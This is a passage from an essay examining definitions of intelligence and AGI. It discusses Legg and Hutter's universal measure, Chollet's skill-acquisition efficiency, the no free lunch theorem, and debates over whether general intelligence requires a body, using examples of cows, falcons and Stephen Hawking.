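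If we draw the boundary between agent and environment at the cow's skin, the whole animal is the agent. Its observations include mouthfuls of grass, and its actions include giving milk, giving off heat and walking to the next patch. Digestion is then a step between input and output, just as thinking is. Legg and Hutter place no limits on how an agent works internally, and write that they do not care whether its internal workings look intelligent. They therefore have no reason to count what the brain does but ignore what the rumen does. In an environment that rewards turning grass into milk, the cow will get more reward than a mathematician.

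They could reply that grass is matter, not information, and that their formula covers only systems that receive and produce information. This is a good reason not to treat a mouthful of grass as an observation, but it doesn't exclude all of metabolism. An animal that keeps its temperature steady responds to readings from its own sensors, and we can describe those readings and responses in symbols as easily as a game of chess.

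The boundary also affects where goals come from. In the formula the environment provides the rewards, but Legg and Hutter concede that this is artificial for people, since the pain of touching something hot arises inside the person. Giving the agent complete control of its rewards would let it give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system. In a cow, much of that system would be metabolic, because the state of its blood and stomach makes it hungry. Metabolism would then help determine the cow's goals but would not be part of its ability to achieve them.

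Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, complains that Legg and Hutter's wording glosses over where the agent's boundary lies. Bruiger treats the whole self-maintaining organism as the agent. One drawback is that this moves the word "intelligence" a long way from its usual meaning. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's rule that a scientific definition should stay reasonably close to ordinary use. Chen observes that defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but that being intelligent does not usually mean running fast. The ability to digest grass is also outside the word's usual meaning.

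Carnap allowed a concept to depart from ordinary usage if the change made it more useful for science, as when zoologists adopted a concept of fish that excludes whales. Someone who wants to count digestion as intelligence would need to show a similar gain, such as a law that holds for both digestion and reasoning but not for rusting.

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) requires an intelligent agent to be able to move the boundary itself. Besides learning and monitoring its own performance, the agent must be able to expand or reorganise what it can represent, do and bring about. By this standard, current AI systems fall short because their designers fix all three. A falcon has little scope for adding new kinds of action, whereas a person who learns to fly a glider has added several. On this view, the ability to extend one's body matters more than the body one starts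 with.

### A toy example

Even if the whole organism counts as the agent, keeping its body alive might add very little to its score on Legg and Hutter's measure. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the measure also works for a restricted set of environments, so an example with only two can show why.

Suppose one task is a guessing game with K = 3, which gives it a weight of 2^(−3), or 0.125. The other task is to keep body temperature within safe limits, and it has K = 5 and a weight of 2^(−5), or 0.03125. An agent that earns full reward in the game and none for regulating temperature scores 0.125, while an agent that does the opposite scores 0.03125.

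By this measure, the player is four times as intelligent as the regulator, even if a real body under its control would die within an hour. An agent that earned only 30% of the reward in the game and nothing for regulation would score 0.0375, which is still higher than the perfect regulator's score. An agent that did both perfectly would score 0.15625.

The formula weights each environment by how short its program is, not by how much an animal needs the ability. If regulation had been the simpler environment, the regulator would have scored higher. A crude thermostat is simple to describe, but a realistic simulation of a rumen would need to include its microbes, acids and muscular walls, and ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. The formula would therefore give a cow almost no credit for digestion, even if we counted digestion as something the cow does.

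Legg and Hutter's measure would also give almost no credit for chess, because an agent scores high by finding regularities in a great many environments, and no single accomplishment makes much difference. Legg and Hutter would not want survival to decide how intelligent an agent is either. In discussing tests for animals, they remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

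### The choice of reference machine

Another problem with the weights is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter call the computer that defines K the reference machine. If we replaced it with one that had a built-in instruction for regulating temperature but needed a longer program for the guessing game, K might be 2 for body regulation and 6 for the game.

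| Agent | Score on the original machine | Score on the new machine |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 0.125 | 0.015625 |
| Regulator | 0.03125 | 0.25 |

The regulator now scores 16 times as high as the player, although neither agent has changed.

Any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching computers can increase K by no more than the length of that program. That length may be a small proportion of K for very complex environments, but it can exceed K for simple ones, which carry the most weight.

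Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent. They suggest allowing only simple machines and expect the choice among these to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, but they concede that nobody had found an elegant solution. Bennett (2025) goes further in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, arguing that the choice of machine can make any software agent optimal.

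Someone could therefore choose a machine on which digestion has a short description, or a different machine, depending on whether they think digestion is important. Requiring a simple machine seems reasonable, and would rule out one with a built-in description of a rumen. But that requirement is a further decision that doesn't follow from the idea of achieving goals in many environments.

Nobody can calculate the exact scores, because no algorithm can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accepts that the measure is a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues, rejects the measure as a goal for AI, arguing that no finite system could do well in all computable environments.

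### Learning to fly

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues that it is a mistake to measure intelligence by skill, because developers can give a system any level of skill by building in the solution or supplying unlimited practice. For example, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

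Chollet argues that skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person because nobody is born knowing chess. A good player must have learned it, and the ability to learn chess is useful for learning other things. Skill at flying is much weaker evidence of intelligence in a falcon, because a falcon inherits much of what it needs to fly.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

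skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and one then multiplies this by the value placed on the task and averages over a chosen range of tasks. The terms have particular meanings:

- Skill is the level of performance the system reaches.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system has at the start, from 0 to 1.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while training, measured against the length of the solution.
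- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing if one has only the system's starting state and the simplest program that handles the training situations.

Flight can serve as an example, using invented numbers. One bird flies almost entirely by instinct. It has priors of 0.9, gains 0.05 from experience and faces a generalization difficulty of 0.05. If its skill is 1, its flying contributes 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.05. Another bird has a damaged wing and has to learn to fly again in unfamiliar mountain winds. It has priors of only 0.5 and gains 0.2 from practice, which leaves a generalization difficulty of 0.3. If it reaches the same skill, the two birds may look equally impressive in the air, but the second has had to learn much more. Its flying contributes 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43, which is roughly eight times as much.

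The same reasoning applies to robots. If engineers give a robot a finished walking controller, its walking is mostly a prior and counts little toward its intelligence, but working out how to walk after losing a leg counts more.

Whether flying counts depends on the value one gives it, which Chollet regards as a subjective choice. Under this approach, someone measuring human-like intelligence should give no value to tasks irrelevant to human life. The mathematics allows for bodies, since a system's inputs and outputs can be an animal's senses and muscles. But Chollet considers inborn reflexes, such as a baby's grasp, too specific to be of interest unless one wants to build an artificial human body. Chollet's test in the same paper, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles on coloured grids, so it doesn't measure bodily abilities.

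Chollet acknowledges the bias in such choices. People see intelligence in language and tool use because they recognise themselves in them, but they do not see it in an octopus's camouflage, which is also complex and highly adaptable. Chollet also draws a close parallel between minds and bodies. Human bodies evolved for running on the African savanna, yet people use them to climb Everest and play basketball, so human physical ability, like human thought, is general in a limited sense. Chollet uses this as an analogy and does not propose combining physical ability with intelligence.

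Digestion would do badly by this standard even if we chose to value it, because so much of it is inborn. The immune system would do better. After a single infection with a new virus, it can often recognise that virus and sometimes related strains. If the whole organism is the agent and resisting disease is one of the tasks, this is efficient learning from little experience. Chollet's formula for efficiency gives no reason to exclude it, so anyone who wanted to exclude it would have to choose a different agent or different tasks.

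### Novel goals

The psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai exclude physical and metabolic abilities in their definition of intelligence. In *Defining intelligence* (2024), they define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perceptual-cognitive processes, which include attention, seeing, hearing and combining the senses. They define artificial intelligence the same way, except that the system must achieve the goal through computational algorithms.

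They criticise Legg and Hutter for not requiring goals to be new, and call success at a familiar task achievement or expertise rather than intelligence. A falcon's thousandth dive at a pigeon would show expertise at best, while its first attempt at very different prey might show intelligence. They also think Chollet concentrates too much on learning, which is only one of the abilities that make up human intelligence. Under their definition, someone who solves an unfamiliar problem at the first attempt shows intelligence whether or not they learned anything.

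Their other objection to Legg and Hutter's universal definition is that it doesn't specify how an agent achieves its goals. This objection matters more for bodily abilities. If a cow's stomach digests a plant that no cow has eaten before, the goal may be new, but the cow has not achieved it by perceiving or thinking. Requiring that goals be achieved through perception or thought excludes digestion and healing, however well they work, without anyone having to decide where the agent ends. The requirement includes perceptual competence, at least in people, and physical competence to the extent that perception and thought guide the movement.

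But the requirement has an odd result when one compares people with machines. Suppose a robot is in unfamiliar cold and an algorithm works out how to keep its battery from failing. This counts as artificial intelligence, because the robot has achieved a novel goal through computation. If a person stays alive in the same cold because their blood vessels narrow and they start to shiver, this does not count, because it is not a perceptual-cognitive process. The requirement treats the two cases differently simply because engineers use software for regulation that a body does largely with reflexes. Gignac and Szodorai could avoid this by counting only the algorithms that do the work of perception and thought, but they define a computational algorithm as any set of rules a computer uses to accomplish a task.

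### Adaptation under limited resources

Other definitions treat intelligence as adaptation. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines it as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that such a system is finite and works in real time, and that nobody has specified its tasks before building it. The resources Wang means are storage space and processing time, not food or electricity. A computer with unlimited electricity would still lack resources in this sense if it had more to think about than it had time for.

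Wang uses "adaptation" more narrowly than biologists do. He means summarising past experience to predict what will happen next, and dividing limited resources among unlimited demands. A hare whose coat turns white in winter has adapted in the biologist's sense, but not obviously in Wang's. Gignac and Szodorai object that adaptation is too broad an idea because many different things can cause it. This objection is weaker if the word is used in Wang's sense.

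*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) suggests that Wang's idea of adaptation seems to assume that a system survives and continues to exist as an individual. This assumption would make survival a precondition of intelligence rather than a component of it. The paper contrasts Wang's definition with Weaver's "open-ended intelligence", which includes the ability to maintain a system's individual existence. Weaver's wording makes survival a component, and so comes much closer to counting metabolism as part of intelligence.

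Legg and Hutter argue that a definition of intelligence should not limit an agent's resources. If such limits are a fact of nature, the definition need not mention them, and if they are not, it would be strange to call an immensely powerful machine unintelligent because it had resources to spare. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This seems right about the ordinary meaning of "intelligent", though an engineer might well be more impressed by a smaller brain that performed equally well.

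Bennett adopts Wang's definition but takes more account of the body. Changing the hardware that runs an AI program, or the surroundings in which someone judges the result, can turn success into failure, so Bennett considers it pointless to make claims about intelligence from the program alone. For Bennett, the idea of AI as a software mind separate from its body is a modern version of Descartes' theory that mind and body meet in the pineal gland. Bennett treats body, environment and goals together as a task, and measures intelligence by the range of tasks a system can complete.

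### Energy as a cost

Bennett's account of adaptability includes how much energy a system needs, as well as how fast it adapts. This doesn't by itself make metabolic competence part of adaptability, because metabolic competence is partly the ability to obtain energy, which is different from needing little of it.

Two robots could learn the same tasks equally fast, with one drawing 100 watts from a wall socket and the other using 300 watts from its own generator, which burns wood it gathers. Only the wood-burning robot has anything like an animal's ability to feed itself, but the robot at the wall socket is more energy-efficient. If the energy limit is the only thing that distinguishes them, the robot that depends on its owner's electricity is the more intelligent.

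The difference is easiest to see when energy is measured separately. In *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) scores a system's intelligence by how well it does a set of tasks, then divides the power it uses by that score. If a brain using 20 watts and a computer using 2,000 watts both scored 10, they would be equally intelligent, but the brain would use 2 watts per unit of intelligence and the computer 200. Neither figure would depend on whether the power came from grass, bread or a nuclear reactor. Chollet similarly treats energy efficiency as one of several kinds of efficiency that a researcher could add to the definition, and remarks that it is particularly relevant to living things.

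Bennett's energy limit therefore rewards using less energy but does not by itself make metabolism part of intelligence. Other parts of the definition come closer to doing so. Bennett holds that a body implies goals of its own. If so, feeding and repairing that body can be among the tasks a system completes. Bennett describes groups of living cells as adapting when they regrow damaged tissue, and compares this to a computer searching for a solution. Bennett also argues that living things adapt better than current AI because they leave much of the control to their smaller parts. On this account healing is a form of adaptation, whereas the formula for universal intelligence would count it only if one drew the boundary widely enough.

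This openness makes it harder to say which of two systems is more intelligent. Under Bennett's rule, one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete all the other's tasks and more. A mathematician can do many things that a cow cannot, but cannot live on grass. If living on grass is one of the tasks, the rule does not rank the mathematician as more adaptable than the cow, unless raising cows for food counts as living on grass.

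## Whether human versatility differs in kind from animal skill

A mathematician cannot live on grass and a cow cannot do mathematics, but most people would still call the mathematician more versatile. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction, give a reason for this in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

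1. A peregrine falcon dives through the air at 240 miles (nearly 390 kilometres) an hour and a sperm whale dives miles below the surface of the sea, but the falcon would drown in the sea and the whale would die if it tried to fly.
2. Humans have flown faster and dived deeper than either animal, inside machines of their own design.
3. Natural selection did not prepare human ancestors for flight or for the deep ocean, so humans have no special instincts for them.
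4. Humans therefore owe these achievements to a versatile ability to solve problems and to learn about unfamiliar domains.
5. This ability to learn is what makes an intelligence general, and it comes in degrees.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the argument to defend the idea of general intelligence. They don't state what it implies for animals, but if a general learner can work out how to fly and dive, then flying and diving look like products of general intelligence rather than components of it.

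### Instincts and hands

Premise 1 is true of falcons and whales, but these are extreme specialists. A guillemot can both fly across the open sea and dive more than 100 metres for fish. This only slightly weakens the argument, because guillemots inherited both abilities rather than working them out.

Premise 3 is also true but incomplete, because humans inherited hands that can hold a file and tie a knot as well as a versatile mind. A whale with an engineer's mind could not build a ship, so comparing people with whales cannot show how much of the difference is due to the mind. Chimpanzees make a better comparison, because they are closely related to us and have dexterous hands. They make simple tools, but no chimpanzee has built anything like a glider. Dexterous hands are therefore not enough, but neither is a mind, since a paralysed engineer who designs an aircraft needs other people or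 machines to build it.

### Whether an aircraft matches a falcon

Whether premise 2 is true depends on how we describe the falcon's feat. Aircraft have long flown faster than falcons, but a fighter jet cannot catch a turning pigeon and carry it to a cliff ledge. A guided missile can hit a turning target, though it is destroyed in the process. People have built separate machines that match parts of the falcon's performance, but no single machine does everything the bird does in a day.

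Most of the people in an aircraft also have no control over its flight, and a passenger can travel faster than a falcon while asleep. A pilot does have control, but learns it by practising with hands and feet, and so extends an ordinary human physical competence to a new setting. An aircraft is a fair substitute for an animal's flight if only getting through the air matters, but much of physical competence is control of one's own body, and for that an aircraft is a poor substitute.

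Yudkowsky and Soares seem to count machines as part of human ability in flight but not in chess. They treat people's inability to play superhuman chess "unaided" as a limit on human intelligence, but people cannot fly unaided either. If machines count, anyone with a chess program can already play superhuman chess, and without machines no one can fly as well as a falcon. A consistent argument would credit people with inventing aircraft and chess programs, but not with how well those machines perform.

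### Individuals and culture

Human minds get the credit in premise 4, but no single mind built an airliner. People with brains much like ours lived for many thousands of years without flying. Later generations could fly because they inherited a larger stock of tools, writing and mathematics. Gary Lupyan made a related point to Scientific American, that teenagers who pass calculus today do something that was out of reach a few hundred years ago, but are not necessarily more intelligent than the adults of that time. Humans as a species have accumulated more knowledge and shifted their learning away from tasks such as growing food.

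The falcon and whale argument therefore compares one bird with the whole history of engineering. A person who grew up without knowledge passed down from others would never fly. Even the well-educated adult Hendrycks and colleagues use as their standard could not build an aircraft alone.

Culture cannot be the whole explanation, though, because individuals have to be able to learn it. Cats have lived alongside people for thousands of years without learning to read. A fairer comparison is between what one human and one animal can learn when others teach them, and humans are far ahead on that too. The comparison is harder with AI, because a language model is trained on much of what people have written. Its knowledge of aerodynamics shows little about whether it could have worked out aerodynamics itself, and new discoveries are better evidence of that ability.

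### Living on grass

Both animals in the argument are remarkable for how they move. Metabolic competence is a harder test, because people have mostly matched it by using other organisms, as farmers do when they keep cows. Biogas plants ferment grass into fuel, but microbes carry out the chemistry, as in the rumen, and people maintain the tanks. A generator that burns plant matter needs no microbes, but it uses none of the energy to repair its own boiler. No machine yet gathers grass, digests it and uses the result to run, repair and rebuild itself, as a cow does.

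How much this counts against the argument depends on whether a product of intelligence has to exist already. Nobody had flown a powered aeroplane in 1900, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that powered flight was beyond human intelligence. A machine that lives on grass may be a similar case. Still, the argument is persuasive about flying and diving because people have done both. For digestion and healing, it rests only on a prediction, so the claim that these are products of general intelligence has much weaker support.

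### Generality as the power to learn

To explain premise 5, Yudkowsky and Soares describe two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the way to each shop, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid the rush hour and even design streets for another town. An inherited skill such as the falcon's dive resembles one of Alice's routes. They advise judging generality by how much something learns rather than how much it knows.

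On this account, people differ from other animals in degree. Mice can learn to navigate a maze, but humans can learn stranger and more complicated things and combine them better. Machines also differ in degree. Deep Blue could play only chess, whereas a variant of the first algorithm to master Go also broke records in chess and excelled at Atari games. The difference between people and other animals is still very large, and humans learn animal skills far more often than animals learn human ones. Some blind people, for example, learn a rough version of the bat's echolocation.

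If generality is the power to learn, a mind can also be general without matching humans. People inherit aptitudes for walking, throwing stones and outwitting each other. A mind that lacked all of these could still learn an enormous variety of subjects. It would score badly on parts of a human baseline because it was unlike a human, not because it was narrow.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality or an agreed way to count challenges and environments. This hardly matters when comparing a human with a fruit fly, but it matters a great deal when comparing a human with a system that can work in a hundred languages and cannot walk.

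### The case that humans are specialists

In a February 2026 paper, Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. They think people confuse two claims. One is that an ordinary educated person can do a wide range of things, including planning, walking, fine handwork and abstract thought. The other is that human intelligence can specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They reject both as circular, because people define generality by what humans do and then treat humans as the model of it.

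In their view, natural selection made humans specialists in surviving in the physical world, and Moravec's paradox is a sign of this. They question whether even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess, since he is much better than other people but programmers can now write a far stronger program without much difficulty. Many animals also do things that humans cannot do well, such as echolocation. They argue that people feel general only because people cannot perceive their own blind spots.

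The chess example is about the level of human ability, not its generality. A decathlete who would lose each event to a specialist is still the more general athlete. Echolocation is better evidence that human abilities are narrow, because it is a kind of task that most people never learn, but it would take many such examples to establish this.

Goldfeder and colleagues also object to a definition by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who describes AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". They call this inconsistent, partly because it refers only to humans and partly because "cognitive" seems to exclude physical tasks like locomotion. This is a fair complaint about the label, and anyone who calls a system general while leaving out walking should explain why. But it doesn't refute the definition, since "general" rarely means "total" (a general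 hospital, for example, provides only medical care).

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

They would replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition, except that they refuse to call the result general and see no need to use humans as the benchmark.

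SAI includes more of the body than most definitions of AGI. Walking and folding laundry are tasks that humans can do, so a system that could never learn them would not qualify. Flying like a falcon would count if it were useful. It is less clear whether metabolism counts, because a machine that lived on grass might be very useful, but it is odd to call digestion a task. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

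The definition is hard to reconcile with their slogan that one AI should fold our proteins and another should fold our laundry. If an SAI can learn to beat people at anything people do, it sounds at least as broad as AGI. They prefer specialists because resources are limited. If a system spreads a fixed amount of energy over more and more tasks, the share for each approaches zero.

This calculation leaves out cases like Beth's map, where an hour of study helps with every route and does not have to be divided among them. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but point out that it can also do harm when the tasks compete for a model's capacity. We therefore need experiments to find out how often specialists outperform generalists. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins,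 as a specialist that did.

*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) similarly holds that human expertise is mostly brittle and tied to particular domains, but it reaches the opposite conclusion about the word "general". It proposes that millions of specialised modules, such as ones for diagnosing retinal diseases or parsing legal documents, would together be a general intelligence. The collection could include a module for flying as easily as one for law. But unless it could add modules itself, its range would depend on its builders, and Yudkowsky and Soares would still ask how much it could learn.

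### LeCun's house cat

At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the SAI paper, argued that no machine can do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can do (The Next Web, *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, 2026). He blamed the way language models learn. He estimated that all the text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, which one person would need about 400,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through vision alone.

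The amount of data only weakly supports the comparison with cats. A kitten climbs and pounces within months, long before it has seen as much as a four-year-old child, so it must inherit much of its skill. By Chollet's standard, skill that is inherited is weaker evidence of intelligence.

LeCun's own idea of intelligence gives a better reason to count what cats do as intelligent. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he sees intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using the predictions to plan. A cat that judges a jump before making it seems to do this, and so may a falcon that aims ahead of a pigeon. LeCun's idea would therefore include physical skills guided by prediction, but it would exclude digestion, because a rumen doesn't predict or plan.

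### The exchange with Hassabis and Musk

The Decoder's article covers a public quarrel between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis in December 2025. LeCun had said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that humans are bad at chess because they lack the memory to search through enough moves. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reported that Musk supported Hassabis with the words "Demis is right".

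Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as the ability to do well across all computable environments. Hassabis made a weaker claim about brains. He conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step calculation.

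Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they are not confusing the two ideas, because they think humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they consider far from obvious, people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. For example, there are about 10^30 different questions that consist of 100 binary digits. If each has a yes-or-no answer, most of the possible answer keys follow no pattern, and a person could learn one of those only by memorising all the answers.

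Every finite system can handle only a small fraction of possible problems, so this limit cannot distinguish a human from a falcon or a pocket calculator. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has a similar weakness, because a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory would be equivalent to a Turing machine but would not learn anything by itself. A Turing machine also handles only symbols, so comparing humans to one doesn't show whether an intelligent system needs hands or a stomach.

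Hassabis's other argument is better. He finds it amazing that people could invent chess and build 747s with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is evidence about breadth, and it resembles the falcon and whale argument. LeCun's remarks about chess don't contradict it, because he was judging how well an unaided brain plays.

### The no free lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem. According to the machine learning version of this theorem, all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem equally likely. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a version that needs only counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and a learner has seen the right answers for m of the inputs. Then k^(n−m) rules fit everything it has seen.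 For any unseen input, each answer is correct under k^(n−m−1) of those rules.

For example, suppose an animal lives among five kinds of berry, each either safe or poisonous, and has tried three of them. Four (2^(5−3)) possible rules about which kinds are safe fit its experience. The fourth kind is safe under two of these rules and poisonous under the other two. If the rules are equally likely, the animal's experience doesn't help it predict whether the fourth kind is safe.

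Goldfeder and colleagues base their objection to universal intelligence partly on this result. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from it that learning can be general only relative to a chosen range of tasks.

The theorem assumes that every problem is equally likely, which doesn't seem true of the world. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that after 1,000 years of blue skies, the assumption would make a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), it would also make general intelligence futile, which contradicts experience. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), David Wolpert, who published the first of the theorems, calls the assumption a tool for proving other results. He does not defend it as a description of reality.

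A version of the theorem covers optimisation, the search for the best of many options. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that it holds for a set of equally likely problems only if shuffling the scores among the options always produces another problem in the set. They report that the kinds of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition.

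Experiments also suggest that very different problems have something in common. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to neural networks designed for vision. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned patterns that held for new data. The researchers attribute this to the networks' tendency to learn simple patterns, which real data from many fields tend to contain. Flying and diving also overlap. The same equations describe the flow of air and water, so an engineer who has learned them for one already knows part of what is needed for the other.

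The theorem therefore rules out a learner that is good at every conceivable problem, but not one that is good at a great many of the problems that actually occur. *The Relativity of AGI* is still right that someone has to choose the range of tasks, and the theorem doesn't help decide whether that range should include walking or digestion.

Preferring simple patterns does not make up for one-sided experience. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the inputs are the 16 strings of four binary digits, and the right answer is always the first digit. A learner trained only on the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably predict 0 every time and get the other eight wrong. A system trained only on text might fail with physical objects for a similar reason, however good it is at learning.

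### Trade-offs between abilities

Alison Gopnik considers AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan", and her objection to general intelligence does not depend on the theorem. She told Scientific American that different problems need different abilities and that no single type of intelligence can do everything. She also said that the conflict between flexible learning and long-term planning in children has parallels in machines.

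Goldfeder and colleagues find the same pattern in biology, citing ecologists who hold that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) separates general intelligence from specialised kinds, such as bat echolocation and bird navigation, and argues that nobody has established the value of general intelligence over evolutionary timescales. Horseshoe crabs have existed for hundreds of millions of years without much of it. But how long a species lasts doesn't show how many kinds of things its members can learn.

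Trade-offs make it unlikely that one system could be the best at everything, but they don't prevent it from being broad. Some trade-offs also matter less to a species that uses tools. The long, narrow wings that suit a gliding albatross would hinder a hawk among trees, and neither bird can change its wings, whereas a person can switch from an aircraft to a submarine. Mental trade-offs are harder to escape, because an adult can't temporarily switch to a child's brain. Software may have more freedom, since a developer can train one model to learn quickly and another to plan, then have them work together.

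## Whether general intelligence requires a body

A developer can make software broader by combining specialised models, but the result still has no body. People who think this matters may be making any of three claims:

- A body is part of general intelligence, so a system without one is less intelligent for that reason alone.
- A system needs a body to acquire general intelligence, because it can learn some things only by sensing and acting.
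- A system needs a body to exercise its intelligence, or to prove that it has any.

One of these claims can be true while the others are false. Someone may learn chess by moving pieces on a board and later play blindfold, calling out the moves. The board helped them learn, but it isn't part of their skill. They still need some way to announce a move, since otherwise nobody could tell they were playing.

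### An alien, a brain in a vat and Stephen Hawking

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 commentary in Nature, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argue that today's large language models already have general intelligence. One objection they answer is that these models have no body. They call this objection an "anthropocentric bias", a habit of treating human traits as essential, and offer three examples against it. A reader's comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, quotes their answer in full. The answer is only a paragraph long, so they leave some of the premises below unstated.

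The argument from the alien:

1. Suppose that an alien without a body talked to us by radio.
2. People would call it intelligent.
3. What people would say about such a case is a good guide to what intelligence is.
4. Therefore intelligence does not require a body.

The argument from the brain in a vat:

1. Suppose that a vat kept a brain alive without the rest of its body.
2. People would call the brain intelligent, and their judgement is again a good guide.
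3. Therefore a brain can be intelligent without a body around it.

The argument from Hawking:

1. The physicist Stephen Hawking lost nearly all his movement and dealt with the world mostly through text and an artificial voice.
2. This did not make him any less intelligent.
3. If movement were part of general intelligence, losing it would have made him less intelligent.
4. Therefore movement is not part of general intelligence.

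Hawking is the only real example, and good evidence that movement is not a component of general intelligence. The brain in a vat suggests the same about the rest of the body, although the vat has to replace the heart, lungs and gut. Neither example shows that a mind could develop without a body, because Hawking grew up with one and so, presumably, did the brain. The alien would show this if it had never had a body, but nobody has met such an alien, and anyone who thinks minds need bodies to learn will deny that it could exist.

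### The charge of bias

Chen and colleagues informally define general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, finds it puzzling that they then call it biased to count tasks that use the motor system, since their own definition makes humans the standard. If motor control is among the core cognitive abilities of humans, an alien without it may be intelligent, but it does not have general intelligence as they define it.

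Story has found a real inconsistency, but it does not show that AGI requires a body. The words "almost all" allow for some gaps, and motor control might be one of them. In Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, for example, it is a single ability within one of ten faculties. Chen and colleagues could also reply that moving is not a cognitive task, but this would exclude it by definition and make the alien example unnecessary.

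Will Conner, another commenter, thinks the charge of bias is unfair because no serious expert he knows of believes that intelligence requires a human body. He notes that many experts are willing to call some molluscs intelligent. In a University of California article about the commentary, Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues do not require a general intelligence to have every ability, since humans cannot control eight arms independently as an octopus can. Like the example of the falcon's dive, this explains why a system need not match one animal's speciality, but not why it could lack movement altogether.

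### Intelligence and general intelligence

Conner also objects that people might call the alien and the brain intelligent without thinking that either has general intelligence, which is what Chen and colleagues need to show. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to the commentary, identifies a further shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that brings to mind C-3PO and Commander Data. Both are fictional robots with bodies, so a reader who pictures them is already imagining AGI with a body.

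The strength of Conner's objection depends on what the alien says. If it sent only a list of prime numbers, we might call it intelligent without knowing how general its intelligence was. If it also discussed cookery, proved theorems and quickly mastered a game we had just invented, it would seem to lack only movement. Conner suggests that a general intelligence must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. An alien could do all of this by radio, so describing the alien more fully would answer his objection.

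The philosopher Tim Maudlin questions whether good answers show intelligence. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible message, could hold a conversation without being intelligent. Maudlin therefore thinks we should also consider how a system came about and how it works. He would more readily call an alien intelligent than a computer, because the alien presumably evolved, while a large team of engineers built the computer.

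This makes the alien a poor stand-in for a language model, since our confidence in the alien's intelligence may come partly from imagining a living creature at the other end of the radio. But Maudlin's argument concerns a system's history and inner workings rather than its body, so it would still apply to a look-up table that controlled a robot.

### Hawking's childhood

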